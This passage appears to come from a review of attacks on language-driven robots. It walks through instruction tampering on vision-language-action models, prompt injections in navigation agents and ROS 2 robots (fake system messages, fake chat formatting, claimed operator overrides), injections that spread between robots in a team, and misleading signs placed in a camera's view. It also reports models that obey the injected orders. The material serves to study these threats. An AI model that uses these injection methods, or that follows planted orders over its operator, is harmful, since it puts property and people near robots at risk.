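| Overall | 93.9% → 73.3% | × 1.55 | × 1.33 |

The edits transferred well. π0.5 lost 16.7 points overall, π0 lost 26.7, and DeepThinkVLA, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, lost 25.0. On LIBERO-Goal, changing an average of 10 characters was enough to halve the success rate.

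The results for length and violations are harder to interpret. A robot that never finishes its task keeps moving until time runs out, so longer sequences may largely reflect failures. GR00T-N1.5's average on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 134 steps to 515, which suggests that most of its runs reached the limit. Violations were also common without an attack, at 618 per run, or more than three per step. An increase of a third could come from runs that lasted a third longer, without the robot behaving more dangerously at any given moment.

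To find out what the training was worth, Wu and colleagues gave the same tools to GPT-5-mini without training it. It lowered success by 14.5 points, against 16.7 for the trained attacker, but changed 169 characters per instruction instead of 76. Training made the edits smaller and did little for their strength. (The 76 is an average over all three objectives. The attacker trained for task failure changed only 13 characters.)

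SABER has two gaps that affect how to interpret the 20.6-point drop. Wu and colleagues did not test random edits of the same size, and the penalty depends on how many characters change, regardless of meaning. A ten-character edit can misspell "bowl" and "plate", or it can replace one with the other, which changes what the robot is told to do.

### Removing the instruction altogether

SABER did far more damage on LIBERO-Goal than on Spatial or Object, probably because LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects in the same places across its ten tasks, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the other suites, the scene often reveals the task.

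Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO and then corrupted the instructions in several ways. They reported success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Instruction the robot received | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Paraphrase written by a language model | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| Original words in random order | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| Each word masked with 20% probability | 72.7% | 92.7% |
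| Each word masked with 40% probability | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| Each word masked with 60% probability | 22.2% | 69.6% |
| Each word masked with 80% probability | 7.8% | 55.5% |
| "Do something" | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| Nothing | 25.2% | 50.1% |

π0 could score about 90% and still be using the words in its instructions. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, and a shuffled sentence keeps the vocabulary, which is usually enough to pick out one task from ten. Shuffling hurt π0 most on LIBERO-Spatial, where success fell from 96.8% to 83.0%. Word order matters more there because the instruction describes where one object is relative to another.

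The last two rows give evidence that models neglect instructions. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed half its tasks. Zhan and colleagues explain that such models learn which action usually goes with a scene and fall back on it.

Masking removes information and fills the sentence with a symbol that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. π0 did much worse with 80% of the words masked than with an empty instruction, so the symbols themselves must have hurt its performance.

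Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, got almost the same numbers for π0.5 with a different method. They left the instruction unchanged and blocked its influence inside the network. Words can affect a movement in π0.5 directly, when the action expert draws on them, or indirectly, through image patches that already carry information from them. Shi and colleagues blocked both paths and ran 200 trials per suite.

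| LIBERO suite | π0, no instruction | π0.5, no instruction | π0.5, both routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.8% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Object | 41.2% | 51.8% | 46.0% |
| Goal | 4.6% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Long | 25.2% | 72.0% | 71.5% |

Without an instruction, π0.5 scores about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, which is what a robot would score if it picked one of the suite's ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly. On LIBERO-Long, which has the longest tasks, π0.5 scores more than 70% from the scene alone.

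Closing only the indirect route reduced the success rate on LIBERO-Long to zero, compared with 71.5% when both routes were closed. As with the masked words, a corrupted instruction can do more harm than a missing one. An attacker can therefore make a robot fail even on tasks for which it doesn't need the instruction.

OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every task in every suite when Shi and colleagues kept its action tokens from drawing on the prompt text. But that text includes a fixed template around the instruction, so the result shows that OpenVLA needs a prompt but doesn't establish that it understands the instruction.

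### Telling robustness from neglect

SABER's results for π0.5 match this pattern. Success fell by 46.7 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal, where the words matter most, and by 6.7 on Spatial, 0 on Object and 13.3 on Long. With 15 runs per suite, the last three differ by at most two runs. Arbitrary changes in wording probably would not have caused the drop on Goal, because in tests by Zhan and colleagues π0.5 completed 95.0% of that suite's tasks with paraphrased instructions and 94.8% with shuffled words. SABER's attacker found edits that reduced success more, whether by confusing the model or by changing what it was told to do.

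The small drops on the other suites are weaker evidence of security than they seem, because a robot can also withstand text attacks by ignoring its instructions. For example, an arm trained only on demonstrations of the red block going into the bowl might repeat this movement whenever it sees the table. No change to the instruction could make it fail, so it would get a perfect score in a test of text attacks, but it would also pick up the red block when the operator asked for the blue one.

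One correction is to subtract what the robot achieves without any instruction:

retained share = (*S*_attack − *S*_empty) / (*S*_clean − *S*_empty),

where each *S* is a task success rate. With 80% of the words masked, π0.5 scores 55.5%, which looks like more than half its normal performance. The retained share is only 12%, since it scores 50.1% with no words at all. With 20% masked, it retains 94% and π0 retains 69%, so π0.5 does cope better with light damage. The share turns negative when an altered instruction does more harm than none.

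Zhan and colleagues did not make such a correction, and this affects how they rate their own method. Part of it, which they call residual affordance steering, amplifies the difference that the instruction makes:

*s*_steered = *s*(∅) + γ · [*s*(*l*) − *s*(∅)],

where *s*(*l*) is the model's score for an action with instruction *l*, *s*(∅) the score without one, and γ is greater than 1. If the instruction is empty, the bracket is zero and the steering changes nothing. Yet the version of π0 with steering completed 63.4% of its tasks with an empty instruction, up from 25.2%. The gain must come from something else, probably the training, which seems to have made the model better at guessing the task from the scene. Zhan and colleagues count this as greater robustness. For π0.5, their full method raised the average over all nine kinds of instruction by 11.1 points, and two-thirds of the rise came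 from empty instructions, "do something" and 80% masking. In those cases there was little or no order left to follow, and a careful robot would have stayed still or asked.

A direct test of whether a robot follows instructions is to name a different object and see which task it does. When Shi and colleagues replaced "moka pot" with "frypan" in one LIBERO-Long instruction, success fell from 75% to 30%, while several other replacements had little effect. They conclude that the robot often stays with the task it associates with the scene. This implies that "success" here means completing the original task, so the 30% would be runs in which the robot continued with the moka pot although the instruction no longer mentioned it. Scoring the same runs as a security test would reverse their meaning, because the fall to 30% would count as severe damage and the replacements with little effect would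 count as robustness.

Not every VLA is this unresponsive in every scene. OpenVLA complied in 69.4% of cases when Puthumanaillam and colleagues directly requested their attacker's outcome. Checking whether the robot follows a direct request is just as useful for attacks that aim at any failure, because a low failure rate under text attack is good news only if the robot also changes its behavior when the operator changes the order. A robot that works from the scene alone would ignore even an order to stop.

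## Prompt injection in navigation and multi-robot systems

An attacker can misdirect a robot by adding an instruction for the model to follow instead of the operator's. Researchers have tried this form of prompt injection on wheeled robots, a drone planner, and teams of robots that share a kitchen or a warehouse.

### How an observation becomes an order

A planner works out each word of its plan from everything in its prompt:

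*P*(*y*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where the *x*'s are the words of the prompt and the *y*'s are the words of the plan so far. The operator's order, the sensor reports and the notes from earlier steps are all among the *x*'s, and the formula has no term for who wrote which. A developer can put a heading such as "observations" above the sensor reports, but to the model that heading is one more word, so an order inside a report can still work as an order.

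In direct injection, the attacker changes the robot's instructions. For example, if a delivery robot takes its jobs from an online queue, an intruder could add a line to one job sending the parcels to another floor. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the instructions unchanged and inserts words into other data the robot receives. If the same robot transcribes nearby speech, the attacker could play a recording near the lift saying that all parcels now go to another floor.

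Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared direct and indirect prompt injection in a simulated kitchen. They ran LLaMAR, a planning framework for teams of robots, on GPT-4o-mini, and tried to make a single robot break a mug and an egg while it was putting food in the fridge. LLaMAR can't read text in a scene, so for indirect injection they added the words directly to its list of observations, which makes these results an upper bound. Their attack success rate is the share of harmful acts the robot carried out.

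A bare order succeeded 50% of the time in the task description and 20% of the time among the observations. The model seems to have treated the two placements differently, although each rate comes from five runs of two acts, so the gap is only three acts. When the order was presented as a system override, a kitchen notice or a formatted command, the rates for the two placements differed by at most 10 percentage points.

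Direct injection again outperformed indirect injection on a longer task, putting a knife in the microwave, which required four steps in the right order. Averaged over the same three disguises, direct injection achieved 45% on this goal and indirect injection 15%, compared with 57% and 63% for the mug and egg. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that LLaMAR plans subtasks in one module and picks the next action in another, and that only the second receives observations, so an indirect injection never enters the plan. But in their later experiments the planning module writes harmful subtasks after reading an injected observation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

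### Measuring a journey

The success rate of a navigating robot is the share of journeys that end close enough to the goal, with the test suite setting the permitted distance. Navigation error usually means the distance that remains between the robot and the goal when it stops. Path efficiency combines success with the length of the route, most often as "success weighted by path length" (SPL):

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ),

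where *S*ᵢ is 1 if journey *i* succeeded and 0 if not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and *p*ᵢ the length of the route taken. Say the shortest route is 20 metres and the robot makes four journeys. It drives straight to the goal twice, arrives once after a 40-metre detour and gets lost once. The success rate is 75%, and the SPL is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 62.5%.

An attack can affect one measure but not another. A detour lowers the SPL without lowering the success rate. Stopping the robot just outside the permitted distance turns a success into a failure but hardly changes the navigation error. Some studies also use normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW), which compares the whole route with a reference route and equals 1 for a perfect match.

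None of these measures can detect harm the robot does while completing its task. In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs that Nagaraja and colleagues used to compare disguises and goals, the robot completed its task and also did what the attacker wanted. A monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

### False instructions to a robot looking for a can

In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o controlled a simulated wheeled robot that had to find a red can among walls, footballs and another moving robot. A fixed part of the prompt described the task. At each step the model also received a camera image, a plot of LiDAR readings (laser measurements of distances all round the robot), the result of the last command and an instruction in words.

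Their threat model includes a faked camera feed, but they tested only two attacks, both direct injections through the instruction. One kind of instruction openly asked for a crash. The other, which they call goal hijacking, sounded like ordinary caution but worked against the task, for example by telling the robot to steer away from the object it was supposed to find. They replaced 30% to 100% of the instructions in a trial.

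To score the trials they used their own measure, the mission-oriented exploration rate:

MOER = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*ⱼ / *S*_max) · *t*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the number of steps in trial *j* and *S*_max the maximum. The factor *t*ⱼ is *S*_max/*s*ⱼ for a completed trial, 0.6 if time ran out and 0.3 if the trial ended in a crash or after repeated unsafe commands. A completed trial therefore adds exactly 1, however long it took.

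The robot scored 0.5 without an attack. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the project, gives average scores under attack of 0.22 for open sabotage and 0.13 for goal hijacking, with more weight on the heavier attacks. No trial scores below zero, so the success rate cannot be higher than the score. The robot therefore found the can in at most half of the trials without an attack and, on the same weighted average, in at most 13% of those with goal hijacking. The true rates could be much lower, because a robot that wandered until time ran out in every trial could score 0.6, which is higher than the unattacked robot's score.

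GPT-4o also had to state in each reply whether the instruction was an attack. It flagged about a quarter of the openly harmful instructions and none of the goal-hijacking ones. The second result is understandable, because an operator might have a good reason to keep a robot away from something, and such an instruction is suspicious only when compared with the robot's task.

The 2025 experiments covered an empty room, rooms with fixed obstacles, moving obstacles or both, and trials on a physical Pioneer robot. When half of the instructions contained open sabotage, an unprotected robot took 16 steps instead of 7 in the empty room and completed no trials with fixed obstacles or with moving ones. The Pioneer scored 0.36 under open sabotage and 0.25 under goal hijacking. Zhang and colleagues report no attack-free score for the Pioneer, so it is unknown how much the attacks lowered its performance.

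### Refining an injection by trial and error

Zhang and colleagues wrote their false instructions by hand. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, automated this step to attack two navigation agents: NavGPT, which navigates inside buildings, and an outdoor drone planner. The attack is untargeted, so it counts as effective if the agent misses its destination or takes a worse route.

A navigation agent's prompt can dilute an injection as it grows, because every step adds observations and past actions. A language model gives each word piece in its prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If every piece counted equally, an injection of 40 pieces would have 10% of the weight in a prompt of 400 but only 0.5% in a prompt of 8,000. To keep its 10%, each injected piece would need about 22 times the average weight of the other pieces. Real models don't weigh words equally, and a striking order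 can stand out in a long text. Still, the original goal and each new observation keep directing the agent back to its route. Liu and colleagues give this dilution as a reason for optimising the injection, but they do not test it by varying the length of the history.

Their search repeats three operations:

1. **Attack evaluator.** A simulated agent navigates with the candidate injection in its prompt. The evaluator combines route length, navigation error, success and path quality into one weighted score.
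2. **Distribution analyser.** A separate open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, processes the instruction with and without the injection. The analyser measures how far its predictions shift and which words shift most.
3. **Refinement.** Software turns both results into written advice, such as keeping an influential word or reordering a phrase, and then rewrites the injection accordingly.

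The analyser is there because the evaluator's score reveals that an injection failed, but not which words to change. It measures the overall shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over positions *t* in the text:

*D* = (1/*L*) Σₜ Σᵥ *P*_att(*v*) · log [*P*_att(*v*) / *P*_ori(*v*)],

where *P*_ori(*v*) and *P*_att(*v*) are the probabilities of word *v* at that position without and with the injection. Suppose the model originally gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and the injection makes it 50% each. The divergence at that position is then 0.51, against zero for no change. To find the influential positions, the analyser adds the change in the highest probability (here 0.40) to the change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty (here 0.37).

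| Agent | SPL, clean → attacked | Navigation error | nDTW | Attack success rate | Best older injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | 14.3% → 3.6% | 8.49 → 8.76 | 0.38 → 0.30 | 75% | 50% |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | 20.0% → 5.6% | 7.07 → 9.51 | 0.41 → 0.28 | 75% | 50% |
| Drone planner | 60% → 1% | 0 → 81.55 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 100% | 84.6% |

An injection counts as successful here if it makes the mission fail, with a threshold of five standard deviations of the SPL. The overall success rate of 87.5% is the average of 75% indoors and 100% outdoors.

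The drone planner matched its reference routes perfectly until the attack, so the damage there is plain. NavGPT navigated badly to begin with. On GPT-3.5, the attack removed three-quarters of its small SPL but raised the navigation error by only 0.27, presumably metres. (Liu and colleagues define this error once as the final distance to the target and once as the largest deviation from the reference route.)

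The lead over older injections is also uncertain. The indoor success rates would all fit samples of 16. If that was the sample size, 75% means 12 successes and 50% means 8, with overlapping 95% intervals of 51% to 90% and 28% to 72%. The distribution analyser added little to the success rate, which was 69% without it, but lowered the SPL further, from 6.1% to 3.6%.

Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker must build a simulator that resembles the target. The evaluator in the experiments was NavGPT on GPT-3.5, the same agent attacked in the first row of the table. The other two rows are better evidence that an injection works on agents it wasn't tested on beforehand.

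### Speech and distance readings as a way in

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages under named topics such as "scan" or "velocity command". By default, any program on the robot's network can publish to any topic. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) used a simulated TurtleBot3 robot to study how false content reaches a language model through ROS 2.

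The robot reads text from an object, and the model responds with a command to move to zone A or zone B. The harmless text names zone A. Each injected text mentions zone A and then adds an order to go to zone B. This order appears as an open request to ignore the preceding text, as a fake system message on a new line, or inside fake chat formatting. The attack succeeds if the robot goes to zone B. Dorzhiev ran each variant 100 times on each of five models.

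| Model | Parameters | Open override | Fake system message | Fake chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Llama-3.3-70B failed every time, including on the open override that two much smaller models resisted, so a larger model is not always safer. The models also differ in family and training, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of size. Dorzhiev makes the same reservation.

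The 100 runs are less informative than the number suggests. Each variant is a single text, sent again and again to a model set to give its most probable answer, so a result of 0% or 100% mostly confirms that the model is consistent. A sample of 100 different wordings would say more about how often such attacks work. Repetition did matter for DeepSeek, whose hosted version varied from run to run. If the true rate is 61%, a test of five runs has about a one-in-twelve chance of five successes, and Dorzhiev reports that the model had indeed looked fully vulnerable at five runs. (In 15 of the 100 runs DeepSeek took too long to answer, which counted against the attacker.)

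Another reservation is that this robot takes its orders from text on objects, so the true and false orders arrive in the same message, and the model has no separate instruction from an operator to check them against. A person reading a label on which a later sentence replaces the first destination might well go to the later one.

For the speech test, Dorzhiev converted the texts to synthetic speech, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed each recording once. DeepSeek followed the false order in 30 of 30 runs for the override and the fake system message, and in 29 of 30 for the fake formatting. Whisper kept nearly all the words of the fake formatting text but turned its formatting marks into ordinary words. The typed version had worked only 61% of the time, so the marks may have hindered the attack on DeepSeek more than they helped. The recordings were clean audio files, and a noisy corridor would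 be harder for the attacker.

In the LiDAR test, one program sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions and describes them in words, and another adds the description to the model's fixed instructions. Dorzhiev sent false readings, and in all 30 runs of each variant, DeepSeek turned the robot left when the readings showed an obstacle in front and stopped it when they showed obstacles on all sides. It also stopped the robot when the readings showed every direction blocked except the front.

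A robot should turn or stop if those readings are true. A conventional obstacle-avoidance program would react similarly, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence about language models in particular. The false readings contain no instructions, which makes this a perception attack delivered through a prompt, and Dorzhiev prefers the term "context poisoning". The third variant comes closest to an error by the model, because the way ahead was open. The test also left out the robot's real sensor data, which would normally compete with the false readings.

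### From one robot to its teammates

In LLaMAR's standard configuration, a single model call chooses every robot's next action from a prompt that contains all the robots' observations in a fixed order. Nagaraja and colleagues placed a false notice about contaminated objects in one robot's observations and watched what its teammates did. Each row covers five runs.

| Robots in the kitchen | Robot with the false notice | Teammates that acted on it | Team completed its task |
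|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob in 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice in 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5, Charlie in 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Charlie | Neither | 4 of 5 |

The injection spread only to robots later in the prompt. Repeating the test in the second row gave 3 of 5 instead of 5 of 5, and a result of 0 of 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to 43%. The direction of the spread is therefore better established than the percentages. The team in the last row completed 4 tasks under attack and 2 without an attack, but this difference could easily be chance.

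Nagaraja and colleagues explain the direction by saying that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches the notice among Bob's observations. That can't be right for a single call, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first action. Their data suggest that the model may instead give additional jobs to whichever robot is less busy, which is usually a later one. When both robots had the notice, Bob performed an average of 7.2 harmful actions per run and Alice 2.4. In the three-robot runs without an attack, Alice did the most work on the task and Charlie the least. Reversing the order of the robots in the prompt, without changing their places in the kitchen, would help to separate the two explanations.

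The shared call appears to be the main route. When each robot had its own call with only its own observations, Bob acted on Alice's notice in 0 of 5 runs, compared with 3 of 5 with a shared call. The robots still shared a memory. Nagaraja and colleagues tried eleven further wordings without making Bob do any harm. The twelfth falsely presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, and in four of them it appeared in the reasons the model wrote for Bob's actions. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing his own job.

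Other teams have no shared prompt; each robot runs its own model and coordinates with the others by sending messages. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this setup in simulation in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. The attacker jailbroke one robot by talking to it, and its messages then carried the attacker's request to the others. Of 832 unsafe events, 320 came directly from the first robot and 512 from messages that other robots had forwarded. In 86 cases the request had passed through at least five hops.

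Resistance to direct requests did not prevent the spread. In a simulated warehouse patrol, GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests in a preliminary test, but its "infectiousness" under attack was still 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The measure gives extra weight to requests that travel further, so 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the robots misbehaved.

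Two other figures in the study sound worse than they are. The "obedience" score excludes prompts that the first robot refused, so the 1.00 that the model Kimi K2 reached in one scenario means only that the robot carried out every prompt it had accepted. "Stealthiness" is the number of messages among the robots divided by all messages, including the attacker's. It rises when the robots send each other more messages, although this would give anyone monitoring them more to find.

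### What the attacker must already control

A prompt injection attack is worrying only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than their existing access already allows. The table compares the access each attacker needs with what that access would allow without prompt injection.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What else that access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction (Zhang and colleagues) | The robot's instruction field | Ordinary false orders |
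| Refined injection (Liu and colleagues) | A text input, and a simulator that resembles the target | Ordinary false orders |
| Speech (Dorzhiev) | A loudspeaker near the robot's microphone | Noise |
| Distance readings (Dorzhiev) | A program on the robot's internal network | Direct motor commands |
| One robot's observations (Nagaraja and colleagues) | Words that one robot's sensors pick up | Little beyond getting in its way |
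| Conversation (Huang, Liu and colleagues) | Permission to talk to one robot | Ordinary requests to that robot |

An attacker with access to the sensor feed often does not need a language attack. Dorzhiev concedes that an attacker who can publish false LiDAR readings on an unprotected ROS 2 network could also publish motor commands. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' January 2026 survey describes an intruder on the network link who can replace both the sensor data and the model's commands.

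Dorzhiev defends the LiDAR attack on the grounds that it is harder to detect. The commands come from the robot's own controller, the logs show an obstacle and a sensible reaction to it, and a monitor that lets through only commands approved by the model would not block them. This argument is fair for a robot whose motor commands are better protected than its sensor readings, but it applies to false sensor data in general, even on a robot with no language model.

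Language lets an attacker do more with limited access to a robot. An attacker cannot send motor commands through a loudspeaker, but can use it to choose the robot's destination if the robot treats transcribed speech as an order. Language also requires less work from the attacker. To make an arm break a particular mug through raw motor commands, an intruder would have to locate the mug and plan the movement, whereas an injected sentence leaves both tasks to the robot's own software. Finally, a false claim in one robot's messages or in a shared memory may affect the movements of other robots that the attacker cannot access, while full control of one robot's motors moves only that robot.

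## Written signs and labels in the robot's view

An attacker with no access to a robot's software, microphone or network may still be able to place a piece of paper in view of its camera. Words on the paper can act as a false label, which makes the robot misidentify something, or as a written order, which changes the robot's plan even though it has identified everything correctly. Ignoring written orders would not protect the robot from false labels.

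### Fetching a label instead of the object

CLIP, the model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, is prone to errors from misleading labels because of how it was trained. It learned to convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. Words printed in a picture move its list closer to the list for the same words typed, and can outweigh the object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark of handwritten labels, in which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points, with drops for individual models ranging from about 3 to 66 points.

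Their own study, from May 2026, traces this kind of error through a simulated household robot. The robot has to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector called DETIC outlines the objects in view. CLIP then compares a cropped image of each with the name of the wanted object, and if the best match scores above 0.28, the robot records that object as its goal. Without an attack, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker bearing the object's name scores in the same range as the object, so a higher threshold would exclude both.

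The robot stores the result in a 3D map of the home and does not check it again before grasping. In several runs, it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then returned to pick up the sticker because the map listed it as the goal.

Iranmanesh and Liu placed one sticker in each scene, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of them it took the sticker, so a robot sent for a cup would typically have fetched a label reading "cup". In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of the sticker, because the words were visible in the background of the knife's cropped image. The robot delivered the wrong item in seven of those 40 episodes, and in the other 33 it carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down.

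The 59 episodes come from a set of 1,199. Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu used just these episodes so that they could attribute any wrong choice to the sticker. This is a sensible way to isolate the cause, and the robot is unlikely to have picked up 37 stickers by accident. But the rate applies only to the 5% of episodes in which the robot was competent. They also call the viewing conditions uncontrolled, although they put the stickers on unobstructed surfaces facing the robot's expected approach. The simulator counts a grasp as successful if the gripper is close enough, whereas a real gripper might struggle to lift a flat sticker.

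A bigger limitation is that Iranmanesh and Liu added the vulnerable component themselves. The original robot relies on DETIC alone, which by their account doesn't respond to written words. They added CLIP to represent other robots that use it, and confirmed that labels also mislead EmbCLIP, a navigation agent built by others. The study is therefore good evidence of how far a misreading can affect the rest of a robot's software, but it provides little evidence of how often household robots misread things.

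*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on CloudTrack, a system in which a detector finds cars in a drone's camera image and a vision-language model decides which one fits a description. The drone was looking for a patrol car from a particular police department. When a civilian car had the department's name written on it, GPT-4o identified it as the patrol car in 91% of images not used to design the label, compared with none without the label. People also recognise police cars partly by the words on them, so this attack resembles an ordinary disguise. In one example, GPT-4o rejected the real but unmarked police car because it lacked such markings.

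### Written orders on a sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues tested written orders in August 2026, using photographs of a real table. On the table were a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, a red, a green and a blue basket, and a printed note below the baskets. The model received one overhead photograph and a command, and had to choose an object to pick up and a basket, list the steps and give a short explanation. The right answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket.

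They wrote 20 notes, five of each kind:

- Plain labels, such as "Default fruit basket".
- New sorting rules, which assign objects to other baskets.
- Claims of authority, which present the order as coming from the system, the operator or a safety procedure.
- Contradictions, which forbid the right basket, correct the command or suggest an alternative.

Another note, which wished the reader a nice day, served as a control. With 21 notes, three tabletop arrangements, three commands, three models and ten repeats, the study has 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the chosen object and basket matched the note's intended outcome. The table shows the share of successful attacks, averaged over the three commands for each kind of note.

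| Note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rules | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claims of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradictions | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Control | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall rates depend on which notes the researchers wrote. Without the five plain labels, GPT-4o's rate would be 36% and Gemini's 39%. With only the claims of authority, both rates would be at least 70%. An attacker would use the most successful note, a supposed override from the operator, which worked in 80% of trials across the three models.

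The ten repeats add little information because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time. The arrangement of the table also made little difference, so the study is closer to a test of 20 notes than of thousands of independent attacks. Some notes worked on only one model. A note saying to move a carrot instead of a fruit succeeded every time on Gemini with two of the commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

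The complete failure of plain labels offers limited reassurance because the test made it hard for them to work. The notes lay on the table, so "Default fruit basket" was not attached to any basket. None of the five labels named a colour, yet the model had to answer red, green or blue. One label had an arrow pointing up towards the baskets. The blue basket, which was the right answer, stood in the middle of the row in every arrangement, so the arrow pointed to it if the note lay near the middle. A label stuck to the red basket would have been a fairer test.

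The answer format may also have inflated the success of the claims of authority. Some of these notes declared the blue basket out of use or unsafe. A person who had been told to use that basket would probably stop and ask, but the format had no option for asking or refusing. The model's instructions also did not specify whether notices in the workspace had any authority. Choosing another basket may therefore be a reasonable response to a safety notice, even though it is what the attacker wants.

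### Why a more detailed command did not help

The three commands differed in how much they told the model. The shortest asked for a fruit in the blue basket, another asked for a banana in the blue basket, and the longest gave the whole sorting rule and then told the model to begin with a fruit.

| Command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fruit in the blue basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
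| A banana in the blue basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| The full sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |

Attacks succeeded most often when the command included the full rule. Notes giving a new sorting rule never worked against the shorter commands, but when the command included the full rule, they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o, 38% on Gemini and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that stating a rule in the command gives the attacker something to overwrite.

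That explanation fits, but the commands differ in other ways too. The shorter ones name the blue basket as the destination, while the longest mentions all three baskets and leaves the model to work out which one applies. This could make red and green look like acceptable answers. The effect also seems to depend on very few notes. GPT-4o's 20% is 30 of 150 trials, the same number in which a single note appeared with that command. For GPT-4o, naming the banana raised the overall rate almost as much as stating the rule.

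### What the models' explanations show

A keyword search found that the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. Some explanations acknowledged the operator's command but stated that the note took precedence. The models had evidently read the note and treated it as an instruction, so more accurate vision would not have protected them.

Samarakoon and colleagues call this "conscious" compliance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The required reply put the explanation last, so the model may have generated it to justify a choice of basket it had already output. The control note is better evidence that the content of the notes caused the wrong choices.

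When attacks failed, Gemini's explanations mentioned the note and rejected it in 29.6% of cases, Qwen's in 20.2% and GPT-4o's in 11.2%. The other explanations did not mention it. From this, Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen resists mainly because it attends less to text in the scene, and that it complies whenever it mentions a note.

The researchers' own percentages contradict the idea that Qwen's low rate is due only to inattention. Qwen's explanations mentioned the note in all of the roughly 90 attacks that succeeded against it and in about 345 of the 1,710 that failed. It therefore complied with about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. It also mentioned notes less often than the other two models. Qwen may still be vulnerable to larger or more striking signs, as the researchers warn.

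The notes changed the plan in these trials, but the arm stayed still throughout, so the trials did not test what a moving robot would have done with the changed plan.

### Searching for the best words and colours

Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes by hand. Burbano and colleagues searched for effective signs automatically with CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", which chooses the wording and the colours together. One sign has to work in many images, because the attacker won't know exactly where the camera will be. The search therefore looks for the sign π that maximises

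Σᵢ 𝟙[ *f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ; π)) = *y*ᵢ ].

Here *I*ᵢ is an image, *g* adds the sign to it, *p* is the robot's normal prompt, *f* is the model's answer and *y*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the sum counts the images in which the sign works.

Trying every phrase in every colour would take far too long, so a language model first proposes a short list of phrases, using the target model's responses to earlier proposals to improve later ones. A second search then tests combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful and samples more like them. The attack needs only black-box access, but the attacker must be able to query the target model many times and must know the robot's task and its developers' prompt.

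The table shows how often two models from 2024 gave the attacker's answer without and with a sign. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search, and the last two use new photographs of printed signs.

| Task | Effect the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
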